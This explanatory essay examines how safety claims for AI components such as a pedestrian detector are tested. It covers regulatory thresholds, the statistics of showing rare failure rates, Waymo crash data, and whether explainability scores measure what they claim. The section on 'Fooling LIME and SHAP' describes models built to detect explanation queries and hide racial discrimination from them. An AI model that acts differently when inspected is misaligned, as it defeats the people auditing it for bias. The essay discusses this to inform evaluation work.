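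Even finished standards may not contain a pass mark. The international guidelines for evaluating the quality of AI systems, published in January 2026, don't state exact metrics and thresholds, according to AI Standards Hub's *Artificial intelligence — Quality evaluation guidelines for AI systems* (2026). ISO/IEC's technical report on functional safety and AI describes properties, risk factors and methods. It also covers using conventional safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment, in which case the demanding failure target can apply to the safety function instead of the model. ISO/IEC TS 22440, the companion to the next edition of IEC 61508, is meant to go further but was still in draft in 2026. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) listed a specification on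 verifying and validating AI systems as under development.

In aviation, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the notice should help prepare for AI that assists people or teams up with them. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that a second notice will connect these general rules to existing aviation regulations. Organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. So here too, the organisation seeking approval proposes the indicators, although the authority can reject them.

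EASA also told Halldale that the framework initially limits how critical an AI system may be, and doesn't allow certified systems to keep learning in operation. EASA's earlier concept paper excluded AI from design assurance levels A and B, so nobody has to choose a threshold for the most critical functions yet. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. That would be a strict requirement, but it doesn't specify how much understanding is enough.

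### Choosing the metric and aiming for the threshold

There are good reasons to let developers choose their own metrics. A regulator can't know in advance which errors matter for a pedestrian detector, a sepsis alarm and a landing aid, and developers would soon train their models to do well on any fixed official test. But a developer who chooses both the metric and the threshold can make the test much easier to pass.

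A team can improve the measured quantity at the expense of another. Suppose a new version of the detector misses 12 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters and raises 0.03 false alarms per hour. The team lowers the confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian. Misses fall to 4, but false alarms rise to 0.3 per hour, or from 9 to 90 a year for a car that drives 300 hours. If only misses have a limit, the detector passes even though the car brakes unnecessarily almost twice a week. Hawkins has developers compare how missed and false sign detections affect the vehicle, and record the reasons for their choice in a development log.

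The AI Act requires "prior defined" thresholds, but Article 9 doesn't specify that they must be set before training. A team could measure its best model in March, set the threshold just below that result in April and run the official test in May. If the team had to date its derivation of the threshold from the vehicle's injury budget, a reviewer could more easily check whether the threshold changed after the team saw the results.

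Repeated attempts can also produce a pass. Suppose a team submits 20 versions, all with a true miss rate of 1 per 1,000, and tests each on 10,000 fresh encounters. To pass at 95% confidence, a version can have at most 4 misses, and each version has about a 3% chance of that. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 45%. If the versions miss 1.5 per 1,000 instead, that chance is less than 2%. Repetition therefore mainly helps detectors close to the limit, whose developers also have the most reason to try again.

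A fixed limit also gives a team little reason to improve a detector that already meets it. The duty to reduce risk as far as practicable helps because the developer has to explain why the next improvement isn't worth making. Using both would be reasonable, with a limit that no detector may exceed and a duty to consider cheap improvements to detectors that already meet it.

Separating the roles prevents some of these problems. The vehicle engineers can set the limit, and people outside the development team can create the verification data, as Hawkins recommends. A reviewer can also calculate a few measures that the team didn't know about beforehand, such as how often the detector misses children or how often it misses on wet roads. If the detector meets every announced threshold but does much worse on these measures, the team has probably fitted it to the test.

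## Whether testing can show failure rates as low as the targets

A limit of 1 miss per 1,000 encounters is lenient by the standards of safety engineering. If the pedestrian detector has one encounter per 100 hours, this limit allows one miss every 100,000 hours. SIL 3 allows at most one dangerous failure per ten million hours, and the strictest targets for cars and aircraft are around one per billion hours. A test must be very large to support such figures, even if no failures occur.

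### Tests without a failure

Suppose a component fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. It gets through all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The same rule works for continuous operation, with hours in place of trials, if the failure rate is constant.

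To show at most one failure in ten million hours, a tester therefore needs about 30 million hours without a failure, or 3,400 years on one vehicle. The pedestrian detector needs 300,000 encounters without a miss.

A single miss would raise the requirement to about 474,000 encounters. A detector that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true miss rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 encounters without a miss. If the rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

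Getting 300,000 independent encounters and establishing what was really in front of the car in each one is harder than running the detector on them. If each encounter lasts two seconds, one computer could play all the recordings to the detector in a week. If reviewers notice only 90% of the misses, the bound rises by a ninth. If they rely on a second network that misses the same people as the detector, they may record no misses.

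### The original arguments against it

The best-known argument that testing cannot show failure rates this low is about conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure is still too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

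Butler and Finelli then examine whether developers could extrapolate from their progress in fixing bugs. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to show up. Across the six programs in the experiment, this time ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Extrapolation is probably even less reliable for a trained model, because retraining changes many weights at once and can introduce new errors while removing old ones.

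Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by a different route. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a program in advance and sees it run for t hours without failing. With a standard way of representing ignorance, the probability that it survives another s hours is

t / (t + s)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To show a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in the next ten hours, it would have to run for about 10¹⁰ hours without failure, the same figure as Butler and Finelli's. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence, such as a good development process, could make up the difference. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

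These arguments don't rule out testing for every system. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day could be tested to their target in 1.3 years. They don't expect this to help with flight controls, which process at least ten inputs per second. The pedestrian detector falls between these two cases, since it processes 30 frames per second but faces a real demand only once in 100 hours. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. He adds that developers who only follow a standard may then miss opportunities to reduce risk.

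### Miles instead of hours

For driverless cars, the usual reference is a calculation that Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published in 2016. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to keep going until about 96 people had died. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

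Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove the cars safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale. Their arithmetic is still correct, but their assumption of 100 cars is out of date. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

### Starting from prior evidence

A tester can reduce the number of trials by using what is already known about the component. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify one in that detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement from an assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 1 in a million". The calculation then uses the least favourable prior distribution that fits the statement.

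For a test without failures, the least favourable distribution puts the 90% at exactly 1 in a million and the other 10% just above the target. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the rate it refers to and p the target, the odds that the component meets the target after n trials without a failure are at least

θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

For 95% confidence the odds have to reach 19 to 1. With a target of 1 miss in 100,000 encounters and ε at 1 in a million, the detector needs:

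| Prior confidence | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with a prior of 50% needs more encounters than the 300,000 from the classical formula. One who starts at 95% needs no test, because the prior already assumes the conclusion. Between these, the saving is moderate and depends on a figure like 90%, which someone has to derive from development records and experience with similar detectors.

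The method also works poorly after a failure. If the detector misses one pedestrian, the least favourable distribution puts the 90% on a miss rate of zero, which the miss has disproved. The guaranteed confidence then falls to zero unless the assessor also stated a minimum miss rate in advance.

### Simulating the rare cases

In a simulation, a tester can make dangerous situations common and weight the results, as in the test with extra wheelchair users. Suppose a parked van hides the pedestrian until late in 1 of 1,000 real encounters. The tester simulates 10,000 encounters and puts a van in half of them. Each encounter with a van then gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. If the detector misses 50 pedestrians behind vans and nobody else, the estimated miss rate is

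50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁵

Without the weighting, the tester would need about five million simulated encounters to see 50 misses. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues reported larger reductions in testing in *Nature* in 2023. They trained simulated drivers to challenge an automated car at critical moments, and found that this sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

The saving depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. Each encounter without a van has a weight of about 2, so one miss among them would add 2 × 10⁻⁴ to the estimate, twenty times the previous total. A tester who expects trouble behind vans and simulates few wheelchair users could easily get a low estimate because the test included too few of them to reveal a miss. Any error in the assumed frequency of vans also carries over into the estimate. Most importantly, the estimate is valid only if the detector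 responds to simulated pictures as it does to real ones, which testers can check only in situations for which they have real pictures.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are more common than failures, and extreme-value theory offers a way to extrapolate from them. Under fairly general conditions, values beyond a high threshold follow one family of curves. If x is the distance beyond the threshold, the probability of going at least that far is

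(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the probability falls off.

Suppose that in 100 of 10,000 encounters the car stops with less than 2 metres to spare, and that on average these stops fall 0.3 metres short of the 2-metre mark. The car hits the pedestrian if it falls short by more than 2 metres. With 100 near misses, a typical estimate of ξ would be 0, give or take 0.2:

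| ξ | Estimated collisions per encounter |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.2 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The data are compatible with a collision rate anywhere from zero to seven times the allowed 10⁻⁵. More near misses would narrow this range.

A larger sample wouldn't fix the assumption that collisions are extreme versions of near misses. That assumption is plausible for late braking on a wet road. But if the detector doesn't recognise a wheelchair user, the car won't brake for them, and data on ordinary stopping distances wouldn't reveal that failure in advance.

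### Redundant components

The most common way around the problem is to combine several components, each of which needs only a modest failure rate. Butler and Finelli give an example with three programs that vote on each output. If each program fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. With the same individual failure rates but no assumption of independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from 0 to about 10⁻².

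For two detectors with the same miss rate p, where the car brakes if either reports a pedestrian, the effect of correlation is easy to calculate. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss the same pedestrian with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose each detector misses 3 pedestrians per 1,000:

| Correlation ρ | Both miss, per encounter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
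| 0.1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.5 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |

The pair meets a limit of 10⁻⁵ only if the correlation is almost exactly zero. At a correlation of 0.1, which many people would call weak, the pair exceeds the limit by a factor of 30. The first term shrinks with the square of p and the second only in proportion to p, so the correlation term dominates more as the individual detectors improve.

Experiments have found substantial correlation between the failures of separately written versions of a program. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 such versions written and ran them on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and that they failed together so much more often than chance would predict that the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

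Neural networks seem no better. Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann found in 2020 that image classifiers with quite different designs tended to get the same images wrong. For language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated among larger, more accurate models. None of these results gives a value of ρ for pedestrian detectors, but they make a value near zero hard to believe for two networks trained on similar pictures. A radar and a camera have less in common, though a parked van can hide a pedestrian from both.

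A developer could try to measure the correlation between versions instead of assuming they fail independently. Butler and Finelli show that this again requires too much testing. Suppose one version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure. They might conclude that the versions are independent and calculate a joint failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is a thousand times too low. To show that two pedestrian detectors both miss in at most 1 encounter in 100,000, a tester needs 300,000 encounters without a double miss, as many as for a single detector with the same target.

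Redundancy can still make a car much safer. The difficulty is in showing by how much.

### What driverless fleets have shown

Waymo's taxi service is the largest test of this kind so far. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. The method comes from papers by its own researchers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

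The table gives the counts that Waymo's figures imply for 271.3 million miles. The intervals are calculated from these counts alone, assuming the human rates are exact.

| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 15% to 21% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 15% to 23% |
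| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 3% to 16% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 1% to 15% |

For all four outcomes, the mileage is easily large enough to show that Waymo's cars crash less often. It gives a much less precise estimate of how rare the serious crashes are, since the upper end of that interval is about 14 times the lower. Waymo also relies solely on police reports to classify a crash as serious, and lists the severity as unknown if it couldn't get the report in time. With only 3 serious crashes counted, even a few missing reports would matter.

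The human rates are less certain than the table suggests. Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would be about 26% of the human rate instead of 18%, which is still a large reduction.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the general result with fewer miles. The researchers read the official incident reports up to the end of 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

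At that mileage, there were still too few of the rarer types of crash to show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found one crash with a pedestrian, for a ratio of 0.24 and an interval of 0.03 to 1.69. Three crashes with cyclists gave a ratio of 1.19 and an interval of 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo could have been much better or much worse than human drivers. With five times the mileage, Waymo reports 9 crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

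Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the study, which explains part of the reduction in injuries. Teoh and colleagues also stress that crashing less often than human drivers does not make a car "safe".

Waymo's mileage is borderline for comparing its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. In the study's data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on comparable roads. At that rate, they would have had about one in 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none up to 2024 proves little. In 271.3 million miles, they would have had about six. One fatal crash involving Waymo over that distance would show a lower rate than theirs at 95% confidence, but two would narrowly fail to. Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough for a significant result on deaths, and doesn't report them separately.

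The comparison with human drivers is also a much easier test than an absolute target. If the cars averaged 20 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles took about 13.6 million hours. Three serious crashes in that time are about 2 in ten million hours, with an upper bound of nearly 6. A record that clearly beats human drivers therefore doesn't show a rate of one serious crash in ten million hours, let alone one in a billion. (It includes crashes that other people caused, so a limit on the car's own failures would need a different count.)

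### Evidence from earlier versions

Waymo changed its software repeatedly over those 271.3 million miles, but the formula 3/n assumes that the same component faced all n trials. Suppose a developer releases ten versions of the pedestrian detector, and each goes through 30,000 encounters without a miss. The combined 300,000 encounters bound the average miss rate of the ten versions at 1 in 100,000. But the car now runs only the tenth version, and that version's own 30,000 encounters bound its miss rate at only 1 in 10,000.

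Waymo pools all versions because splitting the data would reduce statistical power. It points out that the most recent versions account for most of the miles, and that researchers often group several products when they study a safety technology such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service has prevented injuries so far, but it doesn't show whether next month's release is safe. For that, Waymo instead assesses each release beforehand with other methods, and uses the crash statistics to check them.

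The crash data are too sparse to show most differences between versions. Teoh and colleagues found 1.75 police-reportable crashes per million miles in 2023 (16 crashes) and 1.18 in 2024 (47 crashes). With so few crashes, chance could explain the drop.

How much an update weakens the old evidence depends on how likely it is to have made things worse. Suppose the old detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000. An engineer is 99% sure that the new one is equally good, but if it isn't, it misses 1 in 1,000. The expected miss rate is

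0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

A 1% doubt about the update has doubled the expected rate.

The developer of a detector can partly remedy this by keeping the recordings of all 300,000 encounters and playing them to each new version. If a version misses nobody, the old bound applies to it directly, provided that neither the training data nor the engineers' decisions drew on those recordings. This condition gets harder to meet with every release. The remedy works less well for the software that steers and brakes, because a new version would have acted differently and the recording can't show how the pedestrian might have reacted.

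### What would settle it

Whether testing can show a low enough failure rate depends on the target. The next table assumes a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive 5,000 hours a year, with one encounter per 100 hours and no misses.

| Target per hour | Encounters needed | Hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3,000 | 300,000 | 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 300,000 | 30 million | 6 years |
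| 10⁻⁹ | 30 million | 3 billion | 600 years |

A developer can test for the first target before release, with safety drivers in the cars. Testing on a track would be even quicker, if the staged encounters resemble real ones.

The second is feasible for a large operator. It would take 300,000 recorded encounters, drawn at random from the conditions of use, and a reliable way to establish who was in the road without relying on the detector. The exact version of the detector that goes into the cars would then have to detect every person in those encounters. Prior evidence might reduce the number of encounters to about 100,000. The mix of encounters also has to stay the same, or the developer has to allow for changes in it. For training, the National Academies propose a stricter approach of bringing the risk below the tolerated level for a range of possible mixes. A test on the same principle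 would need enough encounters in each scenario, and therefore more in total.

No developer can test for the third target before release. A million privately owned cars would drive for 3 billion hours in ten years, but their owners and the people around them would bear the risk during that time, and the detector would change many times. Butler and Finelli saw two options, accepting a less demanding target or giving up on measuring the rate, and found neither appealing. Formal proof can't yet replace the test hours, because proofs for camera images cover only small changes to individual test images. A claim of 10⁻⁹ for a camera-based detector would therefore depend mainly on an argument that another part of the car catches what the detector misses, and on a judgement about how independent the two parts are.

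## Whether explainability scores measure explainability

Testers can check the pedestrian detector's misses against the recordings, where a reviewer can see who was in the road, but they have no such record for a saliency map. To mark a map right or wrong, they would need to know which pixels the network relied on, which is what the map is meant to show.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, explain why explainability scores are hard to verify. Developers can check a model's outputs against labels, but they usually can't verify the explanation of an output, so they can't verify a score calculated from it either. They can still test the score's reliability, which is whether it gives consistent results under the same conditions, but not its validity, which is whether it measures the intended property. A bathroom scale that always shows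 5 kg too much is reliable but not valid. But a scale that shows a different weight every minute can't be valid, so failing a reliability test counts against a score.

An explanation also has to suit the person who receives it. Sovrano and colleagues compare five philosophical theories of explanation, and in four of them a good explanation depends on its recipient. They also want metrics to be reproducible and not to rest on subjective judgements, which is hard to achieve while taking the recipient into account. A formula gives everyone the same result but does not account for who receives the explanation. Tests with drivers do, but their results depend on which drivers took part.

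Most of the experiments so far concern faithfulness to what the model computed.

### Maps that ignore the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random values layer by layer, starting at the output, and drew new maps at each stage. Random weights destroy what the network has learned, so a map that explained the trained network ought to change.

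Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same. Plain gradient maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would affect the output, changed, and so did the coarser maps from GradCAM.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks had learned nothing general about what a handwritten zero looks like, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the zero. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training. An edge detector would outline a pedestrian too, and a reviewer could easily take the outline as evidence that the network responds to people.

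Judging maps by eye was misleading for another method, Integrated Gradients. Its map of a bird still looked like the bird after the researchers randomised several layers, even though the rank correlation between the old and new importance values had dropped to zero almost immediately.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome depends on the images. It used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted that object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. When a picture contains a single object, a trained and a random network may produce similar maps partly because there is little else to highlight.

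*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to object detectors, the kind of model in the hypothetical car. Randomising weights takes little compute, so a developer might as well do it. But passing shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way, and the map may still be incorrect.

### Removing pixels and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected to tests such as the deletion score because a model's performance can drop for two reasons. The removed pixels may have carried information, or the network may never have been trained on images with missing pixels.

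To separate these, they removed the pixels from the training images as well as the test images, trained a new network from scratch, and measured its accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the results for randomly chosen pixels were:

| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, original network | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, new network trained on such images | 63.53% |

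More than four fifths of the fall happened because the pictures were unfamiliar to the model. A deletion score without retraining mixes this with the effect it is meant to measure.

Hooker and colleagues then removed the pixels that explanation methods ranked highest. With plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, the new networks were more accurate than after random removal, so these three methods were worse than random choice at finding the pixels the networks needed. This held for three collections of photographs and for every share of pixels removed from 10% to 90%. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which each combine 15 noisy maps into one, did far better than random choice.

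A small artificial example supports the case for retraining. The data had 16 features, only 4 of which were informative, and the researchers deliberately ranked the 12 useless ones highest. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

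Retraining also has problems. It tests a different network from the one in the car, and the new network may use information that the original ignored. If a pedestrian's head and legs each suffice for detection, removing the head barely affects accuracy after retraining, however much the original network relied on it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that the test favours blurry maps. Consistent with this, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had found that smoothing one method's maps was enough to bring its result level with two slightly better methods. Blurry maps probably do better because they remove whole patches, which a network can't fill in from neighbouring pixels.

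For the pedestrian detector, comparing the deletion score with the score from removing pixels in random order partly corrects for the strangeness of the altered pictures, since random removal also produces strange pictures. The correction is incomplete because scattered holes and one large hole may disrupt the network's output to different degrees.

### Scores that disagree with each other

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed reliability tests that psychologists use for questionnaires. They trained a network on small photographs, applied four explanation methods and an edge detector to 10,000 test images, and scored the resulting maps for faithfulness.

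For each image, a score ranks the methods from best to worst. If some methods are more faithful than others, the ranking should be similar from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha measures this similarity, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easier to rank consistently. An accident investigator who chooses the method with the best average score may therefore get one of the worse maps for the frame under investigation.

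Tomsett and colleagues also compared scores that are supposed to measure the same property. The ranges cover the four methods and the edge detector.

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Removing the most important pixels first, and changing single pixels | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| Removing the most important pixels first, and the least important first | 0.11 to 0.77 |
| Filling the removed pixels with the average colour, and with random colours | 0.57 to 0.77 |

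Changing the fill colour changed which method ranked first. Removing the least important pixels first reversed the ranking and put the edge detector, which has no access to the network, among the top methods. A developer can therefore improve a score by trying several versions of it and reporting the best result, without improving the explanation.

The experiment used one network and one data set, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an example of how such scores can be unreliable, not as a general finding. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapted two of their tests to evaluate newer scores.

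### Explanations that disagree with each other

LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular explanation methods, work by altering the input. LIME creates many altered copies and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the output among the input features.

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same output. The researchers then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For news, they compared the 11 words each method ranked as most important in each sentence. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time.

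For photographs, agreement between explanation methods depended on whether they rated regions of an image or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which rated regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient-based methods that rated single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

In a second study, practitioners and researchers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of answers, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. A developer under deadline pressure might favour whichever map shows no zebra stripes.

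Explanation methods define importance differently, so they can disagree without any particular explanation being wrong. Their disagreement does mean there is no single answer to which pixels mattered until someone specifies what the pixels might change to.

Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are correct. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) turns the amount of disagreement between methods into a setting that developers control during training, so two methods may agree about a model because its developer trained it to make them agree.

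### Models built to fool the explainer

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that hide what they do. They started with a model f that predicted whether a defendant would reoffend purely from race, and a harmless model ψ that used an irrelevant feature. They combined the two:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

LIME and SHAP mostly query a model with altered inputs, which often look so unlike real data that a conventional classifier can learn to recognise them. Slack and colleagues used such a classifier to build a model that discriminated by race when judging real defendants but behaved harmlessly when an explanation method queried it. They report that the explanations didn't flag race as important for any defendant in the test set. They did the same with gender in loan data.

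Most developers of pedestrian detectors aren't trying to cheat, but the weakness behind the trick affects them too. An explanation built from pictures with grey patches describes how the detector responds to grey patches, and the detector may behave differently on ordinary streets even if nobody intended it to. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks.

Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim proved a more general limit in 2024. It applies to methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose importance values add up to the change in output and combine linearly across models. For sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks, inferring the model's behavior from these values may be no better than random guessing. They did not show that this usually happens. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly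 to find out.

### Testing the scores themselves

Because they have no true explanations to compare against, Hedström and colleagues check scores for behaviour that a good score should not show. Their software, MetaQuantus, makes two kinds of change to the images or to the network's weights. Tiny changes don't alter the network's output, so they should hardly affect the score. Severe changes do alter the output, so the score should get worse.

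The table gives some of their results for ImageNet, averaged over changes to images and changes to weights. The overall figure also includes two comparisons of how the scores are distributed.

| Score | Methods keep their rank after a tiny change | Score gets worse after a severe change | Overall, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping, a relative of the deletion score | 71% | 72% | 0.70 |
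| Faithfulness correlation | 34% | 51% | 0.48 |
| Max-sensitivity | 93% | 23% | 0.61 |
| Pointing game | 92% | 11% | 0.54 |

Pixel flipping had the best overall result of the ten scores tested. Faithfulness correlation did about as well as chance in both columns. With three methods, a random ranking leaves each in place a third of the time. Max-sensitivity and the pointing game were very steady, but they seldom detected deliberate damage to the network or the image.

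These tests can eliminate bad scores, but a score that passed them all might still measure something other than faithfulness, such as the sharpness of the map.

### Comparing 17 methods with 20 scores

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, ran a much larger comparison called LATEC. They applied 17 explanation methods to several kinds of network processing photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes, and evaluated the results with 20 scores, for a total of 7,560 combinations.

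One study measured how often explainability scores agreed on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. For images, the scores agreed in a large majority of cases on three methods, including SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases on four others. Random rankings would pass the statistical test for agreement in 10% of cases. The type of network and the data set made little difference, so a developer can't avoid the disagreement by choosing a different network.

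Three scores for the simplicity of a map almost always agreed, but their agreement was suspicious. They rated maps with one compact region as more complex than maps with scattered dots, because they treat every pixel separately, whereas a person would find the compact region simpler. Klein and colleagues suspect that these scores worked on the tiny images they were first proposed for but don't work on larger ones.

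They also tried the averaging methods that had performed so well after retraining, and found no substantial gain in faithfulness or stability. The two teams used different scores, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Hooker and colleagues, but it leaves developers without a clear recommendation.

One proposed remedy is to rank explanation methods on many scores and report both the average rank and how much the ranks differ. Expected Gradients, a variant of SHAP, ranked best in the study that proposed this. Using many scores makes it harder to favour a method by choosing a convenient score, but it can't correct an error that all the scores share, such as testing the model on altered images that are unfamiliar to it.

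### Planting a known reason

Researchers can get around the lack of a true explanation to compare against by building models whose reasons they know. In 2022, Yilun Zhou, Serena Booth and colleagues described a way to do this by reassigning labels so that the original content of an image no longer predicts them, then adding a mark that does. A network that predicts the labels of new images must be using the mark, so a good explanation should highlight it. The team found several deficiencies in common explanation methods, including saliency maps.

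The same year, Julius Adebayo, Michael Muelly and others used planted reasons to study a problem similar to that of the zebra stripes. They trained networks that verifiably relied on a misleading feature, then tested whether explanations would reveal it to someone who didn't know what to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially when the feature was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some saliency maps also wrongly indicated that a network relied on a misleading feature. Stripes highlighted in 30 of 200 maps may therefore be a false alarm, and a network may rely on stripes even if no map highlights them.

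Hedström and colleagues warn that the network may not use the planted feature in the way its designers expect. If the mark is a square, for instance, the network might respond to only one corner, and a correct map would then get a bad score. Tomsett and colleagues tried to generate true saliency maps for artificial images, but could do so only for very simple models, and little could be learned from the results about larger ones. In 2023, David Lindner, János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind wrote a program that translates readable code into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, so that its mechanism is known exactly. It is not yet known whether an explanation method that works on such a network also works on a trained one.

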